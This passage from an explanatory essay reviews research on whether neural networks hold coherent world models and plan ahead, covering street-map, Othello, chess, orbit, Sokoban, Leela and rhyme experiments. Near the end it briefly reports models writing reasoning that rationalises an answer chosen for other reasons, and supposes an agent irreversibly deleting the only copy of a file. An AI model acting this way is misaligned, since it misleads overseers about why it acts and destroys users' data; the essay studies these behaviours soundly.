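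The examples from proofs and physics are harder to answer this way, because understanding them requires grasping why someone took a step or proposed a theory, and a record of states does not include that. Another reviewer pointed to AI systems that had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where finding a proof takes more than checking its steps. The paper claims only that having a world model would not be enough for understanding, and does not deny that AI can understand things.

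This criticism is stronger against Ng's remark about understanding than against the view that networks do more than react. A system with no concept of primes could simulate every domino and choose which one to remove so that a bell at the far end rings. It would be acting on a predicted result, though it would have to simulate thousands of dominoes to learn what a person who knew that 641 is prime could tell at once.

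## Evidence that learned world models are patchy

Probes and edits test a network's record of the world one position at a time. A world model in the strong sense must also be coherent, which means that if different series of moves lead to the same position, the network should treat them alike from then on. Some networks fail this test even though they almost never make an illegal move and a probe can read the current state from their activations.

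### Two routes to one corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, treat the world as a set of states with rules for moving between them. Board games and street maps both fit this description.

Suppose a town has four streets running north–south and four running east–west. A driver starts at the south-west corner, (1, 1), where the first number counts columns from the west and the second counts rows from the south. The directions "east, north" lead to (2, 2), and so do "north, east", so any continuation that is legal after one of these histories is legal after the other. A network makes a *compression* error if it allows different continuations after two histories that lead to the same place, for example by allowing "east, east" after the first history but not after the second.

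The directions "east, east, north" lead to (3, 2). The driver can turn in all four directions there, just as at (2, 2), so we can't tell the two intersections apart by checking a single turn. But "east, east" is legal from (2, 2), where it ends at the edge of town, and runs illegally off the map from (3, 2). A network that allows it from both intersections has made a *distinction* error.

The same reasoning explains why single moves are weak evidence. In a town 1,000 streets wide, a program that always answered "east" would be right at 99.9% of intersections without any record of where it was. A theorem from the 1950s guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some series of moves will separate them, but the series may be long.

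Networks give every possible turn at least a tiny probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed only if the network gave each step a probability above 1%.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used real taxi pickups and drop-offs in Manhattan to generate routes through a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained some networks on the shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some on random walks.

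The networks performed very well on the ordinary task. When the shortest-route network was given pairs of places it had not seen together in training, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. The networks did worse on the coherence tests.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Treats histories with the same end point alike | Finds the continuations that separate two states |
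|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map implied by each network's routes. Their program kept the intersections in their real places and added a false street only when it could not explain a route otherwise. For the random-walk network, the map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the blocks between their ends. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

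This control rules out random slips in single turns, but a network with a good map could still sometimes lose track of its position and continue from the wrong intersection. The drawing program would then have to add a false street from the real position to the mistaken one, which might look like a flyover. The drawing alone therefore doesn't show whether the error is in the network's map or in its tracking of position. In either case, the network lacks the persistent record that Marcus asks for.

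The practical effect appeared when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the shortest-route network completed 69% of its journeys, and with a 10% chance it completed 8%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so at 1% per turn roughly two-thirds of journeys would have had no detour, which suggests that a single detour was enough to ruin most routes. The random-walk network still completed 97% of its journeys with a 50% chance of a detour at each turn.

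The shortest-route network closely resembles a compiled policy. A search algorithm planned the routes, and the network learned to reproduce the turns. It reaches distant destinations well when it stays on the route, but it has little ability to recover if something forces it off.

The cut-off used in the coherence scores may treat an inefficient turn as a forbidden one. Training on shortest routes can push the probability of an inefficient turn below 1%, even when the street exists. This could explain many of the distinction errors. It explains compression errors less well, because the efficient turns from an intersection are the same however the driver got there. It doesn't affect the detour results, which depend only on whether the network's preferred turns led to the destination.

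Language models showed a similar gap on logic puzzles about three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. The researchers then gave it pairs of differently worded clues that left the same seating plans open, and asked whether a further statement was possible. It treated the two sets of clues alike in only 21% of cases. Its perfect score on the ordinary puzzles did not reveal this inconsistency, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

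### Planets without gravity

A second test is to teach a network something new from a little data and see what it relies on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for held-out orbits accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton explained them with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The same law applies to falling apples and tides. To test whether the network had anything like Newton's law, the researchers fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a small new task. They gave it the true force on each planet in our solar system at 1% of the points, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly.

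The researchers then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of systems, and used a formula-searching program to find the law implied by its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not include distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

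A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass. A heavy planet and a light one on the same orbit move in the same way, but the force on them differs. Testing a network's force predictions from the path alone could therefore have been unfair, so the researchers included two true force values from each test system in the training data. Within a system, only the distance varied, so a network that could use Newton's law had enough information to calculate the other forces.

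The researchers also gave a small version of the task to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, language models whose training data certainly covered gravity. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. The predictions were mostly poor, but a model could have failed because it didn't identify what the numbers measured, rather than because it hadn't learned the law of gravity.

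*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the result to how the orbit network's data was encoded. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than those for distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the network had learned only roughly which bins were close together, so it couldn't work out distances accurately enough to find a law that depends on them.

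Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that the network learned to recover from small errors. This improved the predictions but did not produce Newton's law. When the network could use 100 past positions, probes found the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could use only two, probes found the force almost perfectly and the dimensions of the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but too few to fit an ellipse.

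So the network with the long memory did have a world model, which was Kepler's. Training did little to favor Newton's, because fitting ellipses gave more accurate long-range predictions. But an ellipse describes only how a planet will move if nothing disturbs it. Predicting what happens after a rocket fires its engine requires knowing the force, and planning depends on predictions of that kind. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. They also used simpler orbits than the original study and looked for the force only with probes, so they haven't shown that their network would pass the fine-tuning test.

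The 2025 study also ran a more abstract version of the same test on Othello. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different move orders that led to the same board. Earlier training on 20 million games did not make a transformer better at this. The networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next. When reconstructing a whole board, they often got some discs wrong without changing which moves were legal.

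Other results from the same paper are more favorable to the networks. On the task of judging whether black or white had more discs, a transformer trained from scratch was right 75% of the time, while one already trained to predict Othello moves was right 96% of the time. The earlier training must have given it a good deal of information about the board. But it seems to lack a tendency to treat the board as the natural unit for any new question, which is a stricter requirement than having a record that guides its moves.

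### A bag of heuristics

Vafa and colleagues suspect that their networks rely on many narrow rules, each of which works for part of the data. The most detailed evidence for this *bag of heuristics* account comes from arithmetic.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. The researchers replaced the activations of one part of a model with those from a different problem and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. In the later layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the right answers. One unit becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range slightly more likely. Others respond to patterns in the input numbers, such as whether one of them falls within a certain range. The researchers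 matched 91% of the most important units to a simple rule of this kind.

No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose one rule favours answers between 150 and 180, another those between 140 and 160, and a third those ending in 8. Only 158 satisfies all three. Combining rules in this way differs from both memorising a table of sums and subtracting column by column. It works within the range the rules cover, which in the main experiments was numbers up to 1,000. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with seven-digit numbers, whereas a child who has learned column subtraction can handle numbers of any length.

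Researchers who studied the internals of Othello-GPT in 2024 reached a similar conclusion. When a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule they found shifts the model's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong because it does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers must correct the record. Other units detect particular patterns of discs that make a move legal. Some units mostly track the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely available early in a game.

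Othello-GPT can have both a bag of heuristics and a world model. The heuristics describe how the network computes, and in this case they largely compute the record of the board that guides its moves. Almost any fast computation looks like a collection of local checks when examined in detail. A pocket calculator, for example, adds numbers with a circuit of simple switches, none of which does addition. Othello-GPT also has only eight layers, too few to replay a game of up to 60 moves one after another, so it has to compute the state of many squares at once from partial evidence.

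A set of rules that covered every case consistently would be indistinguishable from a general procedure in testing. A set with gaps gives a rough world model, which is accurate where training supplied enough rules and wrong elsewhere. An engineer checked that the calculator's switches add correctly for every input that fits, but training provides no such check, so researchers have to look for the gaps.

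### Does more varied data fix it?

The main reply to these findings is that the failures reflect the training data. Expert players avoid bad positions, and shortest routes never double back, so training data drawn from either rarely includes what happens after a strange move. Othello allows a comparison, because Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to the two original versions of Othello-GPT.

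| | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Treats move orders that give the same board alike | 0% | 98% |
| Finds the continuations that separate two boards | 27% | 100% |
| Finishes legally, 1% chance of a forced random move each turn | 66% | 99% |
| Finishes legally, 10% chance | 5% | 97% |

The network trained on random games passes these tests almost perfectly, so next-token training can produce a coherent record of states and moves. This is strong evidence against the view that such training can teach only surface statistics.

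But the random set was also more than 100 times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. The Manhattan experiment has a similar problem, because it compares 91 million random walks with 2.9 million shortest routes. Even the network trained on random walks was limited. When two histories led to the same state, it recognised this only half the time.

Chess experiments from 2026 separate the two factors better. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small networks on chess games, using six sets of games and four training methods. They then played opponents against each network to test whether it was *sound*, meaning that it answers every legal sequence of moves with a legal move. The strongest opponent looks one step ahead and picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability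 to an illegal reply.

None of the networks was sound. Those trained on the larger datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games, yet this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. The test also didn't need a cut-off for which moves the network "allows", because it only checked whether the network's top choice was legal.

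More data helped every kind of network, but training on random games did not prevent illegal moves. With 500,000 games in each training set, the network trained on random games made an illegal move in 95% of games against an opponent that moved at random, compared with 82% for the network trained on high-quality games. The best network was trained on 16 million online games between people, and the strongest opponent beat it a little under 40% of the time.

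Balogh and Jelasity thought this network might look sound because it played sensible moves and so stayed in familiar positions. They tested this by starting games with random moves absent from its training data. After 30 random moves by each side, the opponent's success rate rose to 86%. Some networks also became very unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess are the same in longer games.

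Coverage matters, then, but chess has far too many positions for any set of games to cover. It is unclear why Othello came out so much better. It is a simpler game, and nobody tested an Othello network against this kind of opponent in these experiments. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games makes rare illegal moves, so it can't be perfectly sound either. Soundness is also a very high standard, because the network has to withstand an opponent that reads its probabilities directly and uses them to search for weak spots, which no human player has had to do.

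The chess networks also resemble the models that built a map from their prompt but mostly failed to use it. Balogh and Jelasity tested another opponent, which steered towards positions where a probe read the board badly. It was often worse than random play at forcing illegal moves. When it forced illegal moves from the network trained on online games, about 80% of them were also illegal on the board that the probe read. They conclude that in most of their networks the readable board has no causal role in choosing moves. However, Karvonen's edits to a similar chess model did change its moves. The 2026 probes read only the last layer, where the choice of move is nearly complete. An earlier layer could have used the board and passed on a copy that had no further effect on the move.

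Changing the training objective may work better than changing the games. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* trains networks to predict several future steps at once, which makes their activations more similar for histories that share a future. On small street-like graphs, the similarity between activations for journeys with the same goal and next position rose from 0.22 to 0.32. But the method can also teach networks shortcuts that don't exist. In a toy world with only two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E, it strengthened a step from A to D that never occurred, because C and D both lead to E. Adding terms to the objective that tie each prediction to the network's later activations and to the actual next places raised the similarity to 0.38, and the paper reports fewer false shortcuts and better resistance to disturbances.

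### Illegal moves in chess

The chess networks discussed so far learned only chess, but Marcus's best-known examples concern general chatbots. His 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* describes a game in which ChatGPT moved its queen over a knight, though it had correctly explained, when asked separately, that a queen can't jump over any piece. In another game, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to capture with a pawn that was shielding its own king. Mathieu Acher, the computer scientist who played that game, got o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves.

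Marcus argues that a model can get through the opening by repeating common sequences, but that almost every middlegame position is new, so a system without a record of the board will lose track of the position. The chess networks that failed after unfamiliar openings fit this description well. Karvonen's chess model is a counterexample to his further claim that nobody, as far as he knows, has found a convincing world model in any game more complicated than Othello.

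Models still made illegal moves the following year. *ChessBench* (2026) reports, in a July summary that names Claude as its author, that Claude Opus chose a legal move only 8% of the time. This rose to 73% when the prompt listed all the legal moves. The summary presents the improvement as proof that the model fails to keep track of the board. Language models playing FLUX, the game that Alaswad and colleagues invented, also made invalid moves and lost track of the position.

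The 73% figure deserves more attention than the 8%, because a program with no record of the board could score 100% by copying any item from the list. The model still failed 27% of the time, so those failures must have some cause other than a missing board, such as trouble with the notation or following the instructions. The same trouble probably caused some of the failures without the list. The result is good evidence that this model played chess badly under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about why. Newer models may do better.

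A specialised network with only 86 million weights can learn to make legal moves more than 99.9% of the time in ordinary chess games, so the failures of much larger chatbots don't come from a general inability of neural networks to track a chessboard. A chatbot's training data includes the rules and many games, but its training rarely depended on getting the next chess move right. Researchers could narrow down the cause by having the chatbot write out the position before each move and checking whether it makes illegal moves only when that position is wrong.

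## Whether networks look ahead before they act

A network that represents the chessboard perfectly could still choose its moves by retrieving stored responses. *Look-ahead* means computing something about a later state or output and using it to choose the current action. Researchers can test for this by training a probe to read the later state or output from the network's activations before it acts. They can also change that representation and check whether the action changes as predicted. A third test is to give the network more time to compute and check whether its choices improve, since working out consequences takes time and retrieving a stored response mostly doesn't.

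Without an intervention, a probe that predicts a network's future moves is weak evidence that the network looks ahead. Suppose a commuter always drives home over the same bridge. Anyone who knows where the car is now can predict that it will be on the bridge in ten minutes, even if the driver is thinking about dinner. A probe could similarly predict a network's future moves from its representation of the current position. Better performance with extra time isn't conclusive either, because the time might only help the network process a complicated position.

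Looking ahead also doesn't require search. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. Search means producing several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. A chess player who thinks through one line of play and then follows it has looked ahead without searching.

### Pushing boxes

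In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes on an 8×8 floor.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 Sokoban levels by reward alone. A network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target, and lost a little with every step. The best design had no built-in simulator or search procedure. It had three layers that carry activations forward from one step to the next, and it ran them three times before each action. It solved 99% of new levels, while a rival design with a built-in component for simulating the future solved 84%.

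The researchers then made trained networks pause for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During the pause, the networks' actions had no effect, but their internal computation continued. This raised the success rate on harder levels by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network gained nothing from the same pauses.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. In their view, a planner should generalise to new layouts, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. A behavioural definition can't exclude such a network, even though it might be only a compiled policy, which maps situations to actions without looking ahead. Distinguishing a compiled policy from a planner requires examining the network's internal computation.

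Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their criterion for planning was that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto a given square of the floor, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also output "never". Each probe received only the square's 32 activations in one layer, and did far better than a probe that received the raw observation instead.

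Together, the answers for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually traces connected routes from boxes to targets. The map changes as the network computes. In some levels it first shows an obvious route that is blocked, and then a longer one that works. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the arrows became better predictions of the player's later moves.

To test whether the network uses the map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally, the network takes the short route. As in the Othello experiments, they added directions that the probes had learned to the network's activations. They added the direction for "never" at squares along the short route and the direction for an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits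 of similar size using random directions.

| Layer edited | Player takes long route | Same, random edit | Box takes long route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid that route. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing because random edits there almost never worked.

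These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a similar network on hard levels that it could not solve by greedily pushing the nearest box. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to send a box in another direction, the box went that way 49% of the time. Many edits seemed to fail because they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without causing such a dead end. When they stopped editing partway through a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

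Pausing for six extra steps of computation raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. In levels that it could solve only with this extra time, the network without the pause pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the remaining boxes. The trained network had already learned to gain time on its own. Near the start of a level, it sometimes walks the player in a circle without touching a box, although every step loses points. Its plan is usually worse than average when such a circle begins, and then improves faster than at other times. Forcing the network to pause for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers changed the game so that standing still carried a smaller penalty than walking, the network learned to stand still instead.

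The network has to build its map of arrows afresh for each level, and the way it does so depends on where pushes lead. This counts against a more sceptical reading, in which an arrow pointing right means only "if a box is here, push it right" and the map is a set of habits rather than a prediction.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of this procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network marks short pieces of route next to the boxes and the targets. Some of its weights then extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. These weights encode how a push changes a box's position. When a route reaches a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. If two pieces conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The researchers found the same kinds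 of weights in four other networks they had trained separately. Multiplying the weights by 1.4 let a network trained on small boards solve a 40×40 level.

The researchers also erased the network's memory of its plan between steps, while still letting it compute from the current picture. The success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% when they erased the memory in the rest of the network. A network that only reacted to the current picture would have had little need for a stored plan.

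This comes close to what LeCun says networks lack. The network represents, at least in part, how actions change the state of the world, and it uses this to choose actions. It is less clear whether the network searches. In the 2024 study, the researchers looked for a representation of how good each competing plan was and didn't find one, though they had low confidence in this result. The network chooses between routes by suppressing the weaker ones, but a route's strength may not measure its predicted value. Even without full search, the network is a counterexample to the claim that neural networks can only react, although its world is tiny and the rules never change.

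### A chess move two turns ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that combines a neural network with a search procedure. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search procedure. The network passes a position through 15 layers once and outputs a probability for each legal move. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

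One test used chess puzzles with a single winning line. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting both sides' moves. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

Many puzzles don't require look-ahead because the right move looks good on its own, so the researchers removed those that a weaker network could solve. They also removed the puzzles that Leela got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the winning line. About 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles remained.

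For each puzzle, the researchers slightly altered the position, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured how much this changed the log-odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

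Replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares that weren't expected to matter, replacing the activations for the one with the largest effect in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. In the example, h4 is still empty, so it is hard to see why it should matter so much unless the network is using the coming rook move.

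The researchers also found one way this information reaches the choice of the current move. The network's attention mechanism uses about 1.5 million numbers, each of which determines how much information passes from one square to another. Setting just the number that links the square of the third move to the square of the first to zero reduced the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. When the researchers cut the connections that carry information about what a piece could do after the third move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A probe identified the square of the third move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

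The experiments followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they don't show that Leela compares several lines. The puzzles also favour sacrifices, and the effects were weaker when the first move and the opponent's reply landed on different squares. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

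Leela's chess network learned its moves by imitating the results of a search program. It also learned to look ahead to some extent itself, presumably because this helped it reproduce what the search had found. In LeCun's terms, such training should have produced a compiled policy, one that reacts without looking ahead. So how a policy was trained doesn't settle whether it is reactive.

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, however. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but ended up choosing a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, where Jenner's experiments gave similar results with somewhat smaller effects. A separate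 output, which estimates who is winning, rated the position after the correct move higher in 97% of cases.

Leela's last layers seem to favour safe moves, but most of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change let it solve 519 it had missed before, but made it fail 129 it had solved. A preference for safety is probably a good rule in most games, but in these puzzles it overrode a correct calculation. Like the people who played the two-step task, Leela seems to mix planning with habit.

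Leela's network always runs its 15 layers once, so it can't spend extra time on a position. The complete program can search further, and with enough search it finds the winning moves that the network alone had discarded.

### Settling on a rhyme

Language models produce one token at a time, and Anthropic says its researchers guessed that Claude would write a rhyming line more or less word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. To test this, they used the same method as for the question about the capital of Texas. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

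Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. It also changed the earlier words in the line, writing that the man's hunger "was a powerful habit". The original line needed a comparison to end with "rabbit", and the "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like".

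When the researchers suppressed both candidates and activated a feature for "green", which fitted neither the rhyme nor the subject, the model wrote a line ending in "green". The edit worked only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the method may have missed the features.

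These are good results, but they come from one model whose weights are not public. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, using a simpler method. They collected first lines that ended in words from ten rhyme families, such as "sick" and "trick", or "pain" and "rain". To steer a model from one family to another, they took the average activations for each, x̄₁ and x̄₂, and added

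s = 1.5 (x̄₂ − x̄₁)

to a single token at the end of the first line. Except in the models that rhymed worst to begin with, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one. After a first line ending in "wing", one model had written about "true joy" that "will sing". Steered towards words like "light", it wrote "bathed in a golden light".

Researchers also tested whether language models prepare for a rhyme earlier in the line. They took second lines that the models had written to rhyme with a first line, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the same model to supply a new final word. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made that kind of ending more likely. In another task, the models answered questions with a noun, and steering them towards a noun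 that starts with a consonant made them write "a" more often and "an" less often.

Other work limits what this shows. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger models. But when they replaced activations there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. The results of Maar and colleagues conflict with this less than they may seem to, because nearly all of their steering acted on the last word of the first line. The effect at the line break was pronounced only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, whose family Ma and Rui didn't test.

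Changing the activations at the last word of a couplet's first line may just make the model treat "wing" as if it sounded like "light". The model could then read from that word whenever it needed a rhyme, without having chosen one in advance. In Gemma-2-9B, two attention heads (components that copy information between tokens) accounted for most of the effect of changing these activations. They read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but affected the choice of word mainly towards the end of the line. This looks more like storing a rhyme requirement and using it when the rhyme is due than choosing a word such as "rabbit" early and writing towards it. It is still look-ahead, though limited, if the requirement changes the words before the rhyme.

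*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition of planning, in which the same representation must cause both a later word and the earlier words that lead up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" causes them to write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes the output. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead. Steering them towards a planned word elicited some planning, and more of it in larger models. So there is strong evidence that language models look ahead by a word or two, but much weaker evidence that they regularly shape a whole line around its ending, for which Claude is still the clearest case.

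### Preparation or useful leftovers

A model might also hold information that helps predict later words, even though it computed that information only to predict the next token. When it processes "grab it", for example, it may represent the sound of the phrase because the sound helps predict the next token. A later step can then use that representation to find a rhyme.

In 2024, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguished two ways a model's earlier computation can help with later predictions. With "breadcrumbs", what the model computes for the current token also happens to be useful later. With "pre-caching", the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. Next-token training can reward pre-caching even though it scores each prediction separately. Later steps use activations from earlier ones, so when a model predicts the twentieth word badly,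 training also adjusts what it computes at the fifth.

Wu and his colleagues tested this by training some models so that errors on later words could not adjust earlier computations. These "myopic" models could still leave breadcrumbs, meaning computations for the current word that also help with later ones, but training did not reward them for preparing. If ordinary models do much better, they must be preparing. The researchers found clear evidence of preparation on an artificial task that rewarded it. On ordinary text, the results pointed more towards breadcrumbs, although preparation increased with model size.

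The leftovers account explains the smaller models' rhymes well, since representing the sound of a word may be useful to a model as it reads that word. It explains "rabbit" less well, because the model's immediate task at the line break was to write "His", and representing rabbits doesn't seem to help much with that. But even if the representation did begin as a leftover, this wouldn't show that the model is reactive, because the account only explains why the information is there, and the interventions show what effect it has. If the model writes "like" because it represents "rabbit" as a possible ending, then a word it may write later is shaping the word it writes now.

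Some researchers claim that models plan entire responses. Zhichen Dong and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes on a model's activations, recorded before it starts to answer, can predict features of the whole answer, such as its length. Dubois describes this as "a rough plan for the full response", which is a generous description of what a probe can show. Someone who reads the request "explain the causes of the First World War" can also predict a long answer, and the activations may contain no more information than this reader has. To show that they contain a plan, researchers would need to change the predicted length or content inside the model, without changing the request, and see whether the answer changes from its first sentences on.

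### Plans written in the text

The plans discussed so far are inside the model's activations, and Maar and colleagues call them *implicit*. A plan is *explicit* if the model writes it down. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what it means to call them reactive.

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it can do the extra work that hard problems take by writing out its reasoning. It can use ten tokens on one problem and ten thousand on another, and each new token can build on those before it. Written reasoning thus removes the limit that leads some critics to conclude that a model can't reason properly on its own. The Sokoban network similarly walked in circles to get more time. Dubois argues that written reasoning lets a model plan further ahead without changing its design, because the model still only adds tokens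 to a text.

Suppose a coding assistant has to speed up a slow test. It writes that deleting the cache would solve the problem, but that every other test would then take an hour to rebuild its files, so it will delete only one entry. It then issues the command. That last step could be reactive, since the assistant may only be following the sentence it just wrote. But over the whole run, it considered two acts, predicted a result of each and chose between them. If the predictions actually determined the choice, the run meets the definition of choice by prediction.

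A program can plan even if none of its individual steps does. A chess program that searches four moves ahead consists of simple instructions, none of which looks ahead. In LeCun's own design, the world model computes the next state from the current one in a single pass, without planning. If a language model could only react because each of its steps responds only to the text so far, then by the same reasoning every planning program would be reactive too.

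The label "reactive" can also be wrong for a single step. Claude had not written out a plan when it wrote "like", but the word depended on an ending it had not yet reached. And the steps are less separate than they appear, because each can use activations from earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves. So some steps may be reactive while others are not, and a run may not be reactive as a whole even if every step in it is.

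The three tests from the beginning of this section also apply to written plans. The first is trivial, because anyone can read the plan. For the second, researchers can edit the text. If they change the assistant's sentence to say that rebuilding takes two seconds, the assistant should now delete the whole cache. If it still deletes only one entry, the prediction probably had no effect on the choice. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer and the model then writes reasoning that supports that answer. In those cases the model seems to have selected the answer before writing the reasoning, so any look-ahead happened in the activations, and the written reasoning may not give the true cause. For the third, researchers can vary how much the model writes before it acts and see whether its choices improve when it writes more.

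An agent can reach its goal without predicting anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a *harness*, a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools it selects and gives it the results. This lets the agent reason, act, observe what happened and reason again. For example, it can try a command, get an error and try another until it reaches its goal, much as Brooks's robots got around an office.

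Mistakes that can't be undone, like those in Sokoban, are a better way to distinguish foresight from reaction. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file and then apologises has responded to a consequence without foreseeing it. One that makes a backup first may have foreseen the loss, or it may only have learned the habit from the many texts that recommend it. To find out which, researchers could give it a file of passwords that nobody is allowed to copy and see whether it still makes a backup.

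## Whether a network represents why it acts

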